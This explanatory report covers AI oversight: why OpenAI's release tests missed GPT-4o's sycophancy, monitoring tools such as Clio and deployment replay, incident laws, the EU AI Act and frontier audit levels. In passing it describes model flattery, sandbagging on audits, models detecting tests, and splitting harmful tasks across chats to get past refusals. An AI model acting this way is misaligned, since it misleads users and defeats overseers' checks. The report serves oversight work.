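A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people. A user asks about a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

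OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, then put more emphasis on the combination of changes in its second explanation. Both explanations are plausible. To tell which is right, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time, and it did not report such an experiment in either explanation.

### What the tests measured

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on stored prompts, covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, which dealt mostly with malicious users, and had experts on its staff talk to the model. Finally, in an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users to compare their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one.

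The automated test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about changes in tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results despite the experts' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

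No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The A/B test was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had just rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up, so it was likely to do well on those ratings even if it was sycophantic.

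A modest sample might have been enough to detect the change if staff had checked for the right behavior. Suppose they had graded 2,000 conversations with each version for unjustified agreement, and found it in 5% of the old version's conversations and 8% of the new one's. That difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it would hardly ever occur by chance.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's impression. Volunteers may get to try some updates early, and OpenAI said it would announce even subtle changes, with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference. The promise about testers'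 impressions will be the hardest to keep, because someone will probably dislike every new version and OpenAI has not said how much unease is enough to stop a launch.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users, checks the results and then widens access. If OpenAI had kept the update to 1% of ChatGPT users over the weekend, it would have reached about five million people instead of potentially hundreds of millions.

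Releasing an update in stages doesn't help if the provider measures the wrong thing at each stage, and OpenAI's A/B test was already a small first stage. Some harms also develop too slowly to appear in a short trial. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and a weekend trial can't show how a month of flattery affects someone's judgement. Longer stages would reveal more of these harms, but they would also delay improvements for other users.

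Rolling back to an earlier version requires the provider to keep that version ready and to have the capacity to switch hundreds of millions of users back without an outage. A new system prompt is quicker, but it only covers up what the model learned in training. Neither method helps people who have already acted on bad advice. Developers can't roll back open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues called such models "impossible to retract".

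### Classifiers, human reviewers and user reports

Once a model is in use, providers rely heavily on classifiers, automatic filters that label conversations. A classifier can check huge numbers of messages and block a reply or flag an account, but only for problems it was trained to recognise.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the classifiers used by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, with another model's ratings of how worrying conversations were. The correlation was 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with job applications, possibly because CVs are full of personal details. They had also flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group about writing a novel with extreme sexual and violent content. Those classifiers are two years old, but looking for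 whole categories of error still makes sense.

Human reviewers understand context better, but they can read only a tiny share of conversations, and users may not want them to read any. In 2024, only a small number of authorised staff at Anthropic could review conversations flagged for breaking the rules.

User reports cost the provider little, but they come from an unrepresentative group. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Flattery is especially hard to catch this way because it makes people happy. Thumbs-up ratings helped to make the April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic, but user feedback after the release helped to reveal the fault, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up.

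### Clio, from conversations to clusters

Classifiers and reviewers mostly look for known problems. Anthropic built Clio, which it described publicly in December 2024, to find unexpected ones without staff having to read users' conversations. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. In one public example, someone asked how to make a father in a Minecraft mod, and the summary said that the user wanted help creating a father character.
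2. **Cluster.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are similar. The Minecraft request joined others about developing video games.
3. **Describe.** A model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. It also sorts the groups into broader categories.
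4. **Filter.** Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes any description that still reveals something private.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. Claude had written the conversations to fit assigned topics, so real ones are probably harder to sort. Staff also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations that covered several subjects.

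In the privacy test, about 10% of 5,000 real conversations contained private information. The share fell to 1.5% in the summaries and to zero in the final descriptions. Another AI model made these judgements, and it had been right about 98% of the time on examples with known answers.

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a different version of Clio that the company uses for safety work. This version skips the filtering step, and a few authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, so a classifier that checked conversations one at a time would have had nothing to flag.

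Clio can miss a single case of catastrophic misuse, because one case does not form a cluster, and it can't show what people do after they close the chat. It might also have missed GPT-4o's flattery. If analysts group conversations by what users asked for, flattering replies will be spread across coding, cooking and career advice instead of forming their own group. To find them, analysts would need to ask about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking whether the model ever pushes back on the user.

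### Tools in use in 2026

Anthropic still uses Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Other research on real use works similarly. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, automatic filters removed phone numbers and other identifiers, and classifiers labelled the conversations. The researchers then analysed only the labels and other measurements, and reported results only for groups of more than 200 users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs that Claude was weakening people's control over their own decisions. It examined each conversation separately, so it often could not tell whether people had followed Claude's advice.

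OpenAI now also uses past conversations to test models before release. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, deleting the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. Graders then count how often the new replies show various kinds of bad behaviour. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic to see how accurate its forecast was.

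OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of about ten. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered its forecasts in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, these forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time.

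Replaying conversations also makes tests harder for a model to detect. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled as tests. It correctly labelled conventional tests almost every time.

If OpenAI had used this method in April 2025, it could have seen GPT-4o's replies to thousands of real personal questions before any user did. But staff would still have needed to grade the replies for sycophancy. The method replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it could miss flattery that builds up over many exchanges. It also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would occur 500 times a day on a service that handles 100 million messages daily.

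### The obstacles NIST recorded

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, lists obstacles to monitoring. Workshop participants complained that they had no trusted standards, were often unsure what to measure, and did not know how to respond to anomalies. The correct answers needed to check a system's output often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Human reviewers can't keep up with the volume, and long tasks by AI agents are especially expensive to check.

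Another obstacle is that each company sees only part of the system. The developer of the model behind the hypothetical bank's chatbot doesn't know what the bank charges for an overdraft, and the bank doesn't know when or how the developer retrained the model. Combining their records would help, but the logs may contain personal data that the bank can't legally share without consent. Companies also have little incentive to share, because a firm that reports an incident faces embarrassment and legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to others, including competitors.

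Questions about how people and AI systems affect each other made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research. Rao and colleagues think this area may be neglected, and GPT-4o's sycophancy falls within it. The NIST report records what practitioners said, mostly from notes, but does not measure how common each obstacle is or recommend which to tackle first.

### Incident databases and state laws

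People outside the companies learn about many failures from incident databases. Rao and colleagues mention the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each database has its own criteria, so their totals are hard to compare. The databases also depend heavily on news coverage, so they may include a famous chatbot's minor mistake but miss a serious error at an obscure company. Harm spread thinly over many people is even harder to record. One flattering answer is hardly an incident, but giving millions of people slightly worse advice could do more damage than many of the events that make the news.

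Two American states have made some reporting compulsory for large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU also imposes reporting duties.

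The GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, which reserves the term for grave events, such as a death caused by losing control of a model. The reports also go to a state office, not to the public. Officials may learn about disasters and near-disasters through these laws, but the laws will do little to reveal everyday faults that affect many users.

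The GPT-4o timetable also illustrates the choice between the two deadlines. If the 72 hours had started on Sunday 27 April, the report would have been due on Wednesday, when OpenAI had published only its first, less detailed explanation. OpenAI published the fuller one on Friday, well within 15 days. A short deadline gives officials a chance to act while people are still at risk, but they would need a second report to learn the cause.

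### Who can study the conversations

Providers decide what to study in their usage data and which findings to publish. Almost everything known about why OpenAI's tests missed the GPT-4o fault comes from OpenAI, and no outsider can check it against the data. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that data on real use are "concentrated in a handful of labs".

The providers have some good reasons for this. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing names does not always hide who they are. Business customers have contracts that protect their data. Others could learn how to misuse chatbots from detailed accounts of it. Tamkin and colleagues also mention that rivals could learn about a company's customers from usage data, which is a good reason for the company but not for the public.

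The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, has long wanted researchers to have more data on how people use AI. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) discusses three ways to provide it: users could donate their conversations, companies could publish transparency reports, or companies could share data directly with researchers. Each has a drawback. Donors may differ from other users, companies choose what goes into their reports, and direct sharing carries the greatest privacy risk.

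In spring 2026 Anthropic tried a form of direct sharing. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations for Anthropic Insights to answer. They saw only the resulting categories and counts. Anthropic could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but not because a finding was unwelcome. It removed or edited categories that covered less than 5% of the conversations in each study, mainly those describing how people had got around its safeguards. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which presents the Stanford results, reports that in over half of the conversations people had given Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

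The pilot was an advance, but its data were limited. It left out business customers and companies that build products on Claude, so a bank's chatbot would not have been included. The researchers also couldn't read any conversations to check the categories. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading results. It also warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation, however trivial, if a question requires it to. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, which may limit how many other teams can take part.

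Researchers disagree about how well this method protects users. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's results and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats and showed that an attacker could sometimes recover a person's medical history from the published summaries. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical against the real system. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit should assume a stronger attacker. They want mathematical guarantees of privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues say are difficult to apply to written descriptions. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in each published group, which will protect people better but hide more of the unusual uses that outsiders might want to know about.

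Public data can replace some of the private conversations that outside testers lack. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. An outside tester with access to a new model before release could therefore get a rough idea of how it will behave using only public conversations.

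Privacy is a strong reason not to publish users' conversations, but it does little to justify withholding statistics about them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published the share of replies that were sycophantic before, during and after the release, how many replies it had graded, and the grading instructions. None of this would have identified a user, and an outside auditor could have checked a sample of the grades on OpenAI's own computers.

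## Conformity assessment and monitoring under the EU AI Act

Like American medical device law, the European Union's AI Act requires checks before a product goes on sale and reports afterwards. It covers AI in many fields, from hiring to border control. The company that makes a high-risk AI system, which the Act calls the provider, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, then monitor it in use and report serious incidents.

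### Which rules apply, and from when

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it was published in the Official Journal nine days earlier. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028.

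The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and most duties of providers and deployers. It didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and serious incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*, both articles took effect on 2 August 2026. For now they seem to apply to no systems, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet.

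If a provider sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, the Act covers that type and model only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. An AI component in a product is high-risk if it has a safety function and EU law requires a third party to assess the product. The Omnibus narrowed this group by excluding AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

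Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

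The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. European officials will therefore be able to see who has claimed the exemption and ask why, whereas New York lets employers decide privately that its hiring law doesn't cover them. A provider that concludes its tool falls outside Annex III altogether files nothing, so officials won't see that decision.

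The AI Act ties its classification of products to existing safety law, which has left some gaps. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of custom-made medical devices. Software that informs treatment decisions can belong to the highest risk class if a mistake could kill the patient. But most custom-made devices don't need a third-party assessment, so the AI Act doesn't treat the AI inside them as high-risk.

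### From documentation to CE marking

The provider of a high-risk AI system needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. The provider also needs technical documentation showing that the AI system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. Small companies may provide this documentation in a simplified form. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, so the provider has to explain in the documentation why it thinks its system is accurate enough.

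Providers may carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most high-risk systems in Annex III, and in seven of the eight areas this is the only route the Act offers. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who assesses which systems, and the Omnibus has since revised the part on products.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
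| The other seven areas of Annex III | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body; the maker in some cases, if it has applied harmonised standards |

A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has approved to carry out conformity assessments. Harmonised standards are European standards that spell out how to comply with the Act.

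*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks for self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

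The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, registers in the EU database. Langley (2026), in *EU AI Act conformity assessment explained*, notes that the result is the same by either route. If a notified body took part, its number follows the CE marking, so a buyer can tell which route the provider used. Without a number, the marking is the provider's own statement, which ISO and IEC would call a declaration, not a certificate.

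### What a notified body does

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system, then examines the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data used for training and testing. It can ask for more tests and must carry out its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model only if every other reasonable means has failed. Kim and colleagues had no such legal rights, and their prototype assessments lacked data and performance results.

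If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may retest the system. The provider must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier might not learn of a new model until its next audit.

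The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. The provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. The Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for any third-party assessment required for some systems built on general-purpose models, where the same company makes both the system and the model. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body. The provider still pays, but the notified body acts for the Commission, which can take the work away if it is done badly.

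### Who appoints notified bodies, and how many there are

Each member state has a notifying authority, which checks that an applicant is competent and independent, then notifies the Commission and the other states. Applicants usually demonstrate competence through accreditation. Approval covers only certain types of AI. The Omnibus introduced codes for these types, with separate codes for face recognition and other remote identification, emotion recognition, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as agents.

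The Commission has to publish a list of notified bodies, but it is unclear how many have been approved under the AI Act. By March 2026, at least two companies had been accredited, which is the step before notification. DEKRA says it was the first to be accredited for biometric AI under the Act, and BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation on 24 March. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, accredited both. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a company can't issue certificates under the Act until a member state has notified it.

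For products, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts also assess the AI inside them, under certain conditions. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a body applies on the last day, its notifying authority will have about six months to decide before the product rules apply.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, and to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider describes how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

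The Commission was due to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. Under the Omnibus, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, which gives providers of hiring tools three months to use it before their rules apply. The European Union says the change lets providers suit monitoring to their organisation. However, it will also make plans harder to compare and make it easier for a provider to choose measures that make its product look good.

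Deployers also have duties, because they see the system in use. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months if they control them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* calls their reports a required input to the provider's own monitoring. These duties don't start until the postponed dates.

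### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national body that oversees products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

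The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the type of incident and runs from the day the provider learns of it:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

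The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident until it has informed the authorities. A sensible provider would therefore keep a copy of the faulty version before moving customers to an older one.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. The American database of device reports is bad at revealing such patterns. The European definition of an incident is broader, since it includes discrimination. But someone still has to notice the incident, and the reporting deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of it. This makes Article 72 important, because it requires providers to monitor their systems after release.

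### Changes that need a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

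The rule resembles the FDA's approach to change control plans, but the FDA reviews those plans before it authorises a device. Under internal control, nobody outside the provider reviews the plan. A provider could promise only that each new version will be "tested for accuracy" and then treat almost any retraining as planned. A useful plan would specify the test, the data and the limits for each version.

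### A recruitment tool after a year

Suppose that in January 2028 a company starts selling a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Employment is one of the Annex III areas, and the tool profiles people, so it is high-risk. The company assesses it under internal control.

The provider states in its documentation that it will retrain the tool every January on the previous year's applications. Each version must pass a test on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women, that experienced recruiters have already marked. The tool shortlists 600 of these applicants. The shortlist must include at least 80% of those the recruiters would have interviewed, and the selection rate for each sex must be at least 90% of the rate for the other.

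| | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants found | 84% | 86% |
| Men shortlisted | 305 of 1,000 | 330 of 1,000 |
| Women shortlisted | 295 of 1,000 | 270 of 1,000 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.97 | 0.82 |

In January 2029 the retrained version finds more of the suitable applicants, but it favours men. The gap between men's and women's selection rates is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps two large customers hired mostly men in 2028, and the tool learned from their decisions.

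If the ratio had been 0.93, the company could have released the new version and updated its documentation without a new assessment. At 0.82, the change falls outside the plan and raises doubts about whether the tool still meets the requirements on data and bias. The company can keep the first version, correct the new one, or carry out a new conformity assessment.

The company would also carry out the new assessment itself. It chose the 0.90 limit itself, and the Act sets no figure, so it could decide that 0.82 is acceptable, write down its reasons and sign a new declaration. Discrimination law would still apply. The market surveillance authority could demand the documents and reject the reasoning, but it might never ask for them.

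Suppose the company skips the test and releases the new version. An employer with 50 male and 50 female applicants would typically shortlist about 16 or 17 men and 13 or 14 women. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, so the employer would have no reason to complain. The company could detect the problem by combining results from its customers, as long as it also looked at the larger customers separately. If it found on 1 June that the tool had probably led to unlawful discrimination, its report would be due by 16 June.

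The company should check for ethnic bias too. The Omnibus lets European providers and deployers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, provided that other data isn't enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards.

If the company had first sold the tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only after a significant change in its design, and the company could argue that routine retraining isn't one. Private employers might be using the tool in 2031 without any conformity assessment. The exemption may also discourage improvements, because a redesign that made the tool fairer would bring it under those rules.

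An employer also becomes a provider if it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, and it takes on the provider's duties for that use. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into requirements a provider can check. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but without one the provider has to justify its own interpretation of the Act.

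CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). They expected the Commission to publish the standard's reference later that year.

EN 18286 covers only part of what providers need. The recruitment company could use it to organise its testing and monitoring, but would still need guidance on how accurate and even-handed its tool should be. Biometric providers are affected more directly, because they can't choose self-assessment until standards cover all the requirements. The Commission can fill gaps in the standards with its own rules, called common specifications.

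### Self-assessment and its critics

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, object that internal control is a one-time check with no outside surveillance. They argue that a single inspection can't establish much about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. In their view, the company's response to changes in the system's behaviour is what matters, and only repeated audits can show it. Accreditation bodies benefit from more third-party assessment, but the recruitment tool illustrates the objection, because the same people could set the limit, fail to meet it and excuse the failure.

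They also found a gap in the original rules for products, which in some cases let a notified body examine the AI system without looking at the company's quality management. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus would have allowed the reverse, checking the company without testing the system. The final law largely meets this criticism for products because it requires the quality management system to be assessed and keeps the notified body's powers to examine documentation and order tests. It changes nothing for the seven Annex III areas under internal control.

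The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment as suitable for an initial phase, because certifiers have little experience with risks to fundamental rights. Article 43 lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to those seven areas later, depending on how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Firms can also argue that compulsory outside assessment would delay their products. For example, if 2,000 systems needed assessment and five notified bodies could each handle 40 a year, the last provider would wait ten years.

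This is a good argument against requiring outside assessment for everything at once. It also makes inspections after sale more important. Providers risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but fines deter only providers who expect to be caught. An authority that examined 20 of 2,000 systems a year would need a century to examine them all. It could do better by concentrating on systems that affect many people and choosing some at random, so that any provider could be inspected.

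Outside assessment would not satisfy every critic either. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have also objected to entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers. This arrangement creates the same conflict of interest that other certifiers face.

### Who writes the standards

Another common criticism is that industry writes most of the standards, because companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings and know how the technology works. This causes few problems in a standard for testing lift cables, but a standard on bias may have to specify how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

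The usual reply is that other groups take part and that the Commission decides whether to recognise the resulting standards. CEN-CENELEC says that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. That involvement is useful, but EN 18286 is a quality management standard, so it mostly covers procedures. Consumer and equality groups will have more at stake in the standards on data, bias and accuracy, where they will need enough money and expertise to argue with the companies' engineers.

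### The case for and against the delay

Critics attacked the delay as soon as the Commission proposed it. In Euronews (2025), Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, called it a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy that would harm consumers. He gave the example of someone refused a loan because of a biased model.

The European Union defends the delay in the Omnibus itself. It says that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards were late and national authorities were set up late, that consultations had shown a need for more help with compliance, and that the changes don't reduce protection.

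The argument about standards is fair where the Act is vague, as it is on accuracy. But a provider doesn't need a European standard to describe its training data, keep logs or register its product, and the EU could have let those duties start on time. The claim that protection is unchanged is also hard to accept, because people who apply for jobs or loans before December 2027 won't have the Act's safeguards, and some will lack them for much longer because of the exemption for older systems.

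### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models do not go through the conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require these developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it calls for independent evaluations in many cases.

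The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission can request information, demand corrective measures and impose sanctions. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can require the developer to give them access to the model, so the experts would work for the regulator rather than the developer.

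## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Most outsiders who have examined a frontier developer did so at the company's invitation, and the company decided what they saw, how long they stayed and often what they could publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter arrangement that borrows from financial auditing. An independent auditor would use non-public information to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse of the AI, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

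The proposal has nearly 50 authors, who don't all endorse every part of it. They include staff of the evaluator METR and of AIUC, which runs AIUC-1. Both organizations could get more work if developers adopted the proposal.

Most outside work so far has been less thorough than an audit. Evaluators may test a new model for a few days or weeks before its release, or review a report in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. These reviewers criticise the company's argument rather than gathering evidence and reaching their own conclusion, as an auditor would.

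### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

AAL-1 (limited assurance) covers one system. The auditors test it through an API, as customers' software does, but they also get several versions of the model, can switch its safety filters on and off, and can read the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company gives them an organisation chart, a few internal documents and interviews with key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring contradictions between the company's policies and its documents, but they would miss a system that nobody told them about.

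For AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditors study the company's practices as well as one or more of its systems. They get a partial view of the models' internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of incidents and important decisions. They also interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests, look for sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test) and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These steps should expose cherry-picked results or a safety rule that staff ignore. The auditors still assume that their samples are typical and that the company isn't trying to deceive them.

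At AAL-3, high assurance, auditors no longer assume that the company is honest. They stay for years, can examine any system or decision, and have complete access to the models. One of their tools is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work it has declared. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, which can provide 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If training, customer traffic and repairs account for 204 million, the remaining 12 million are equivalent to about 5,600 chips running all quarter, possibly on a model the company hasn't disclosed to the auditors.

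AAL-4, very high assurance, should hold up even against a determined and well-funded cheat. Auditors would use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and rewards for employees who reveal undeclared computing. Several teams would work independently of one another. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

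| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost estimates are rough guesses, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments in the technology. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

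Even several million dollars a year for audits is little to a company that spends billions on chips. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because an auditor who can inspect a model could also leak it. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors. The auditors need protection too, since a company that sees their test questions can train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a secure computing environment that protects both sides, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

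If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

### The company as well as the model

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen.

A developer runs many versions of its models, and the public one may be the best protected. Anthropic, for example, uses automatic filters to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on contractors' conversations. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot would have missed this gap.

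The same model can also become riskier when someone gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. A model that refuses a harmful task may still complete it if a user splits it into harmless-looking pieces across separate chats. Protecting the public product well is of little use if a thief can copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it without safeguards.

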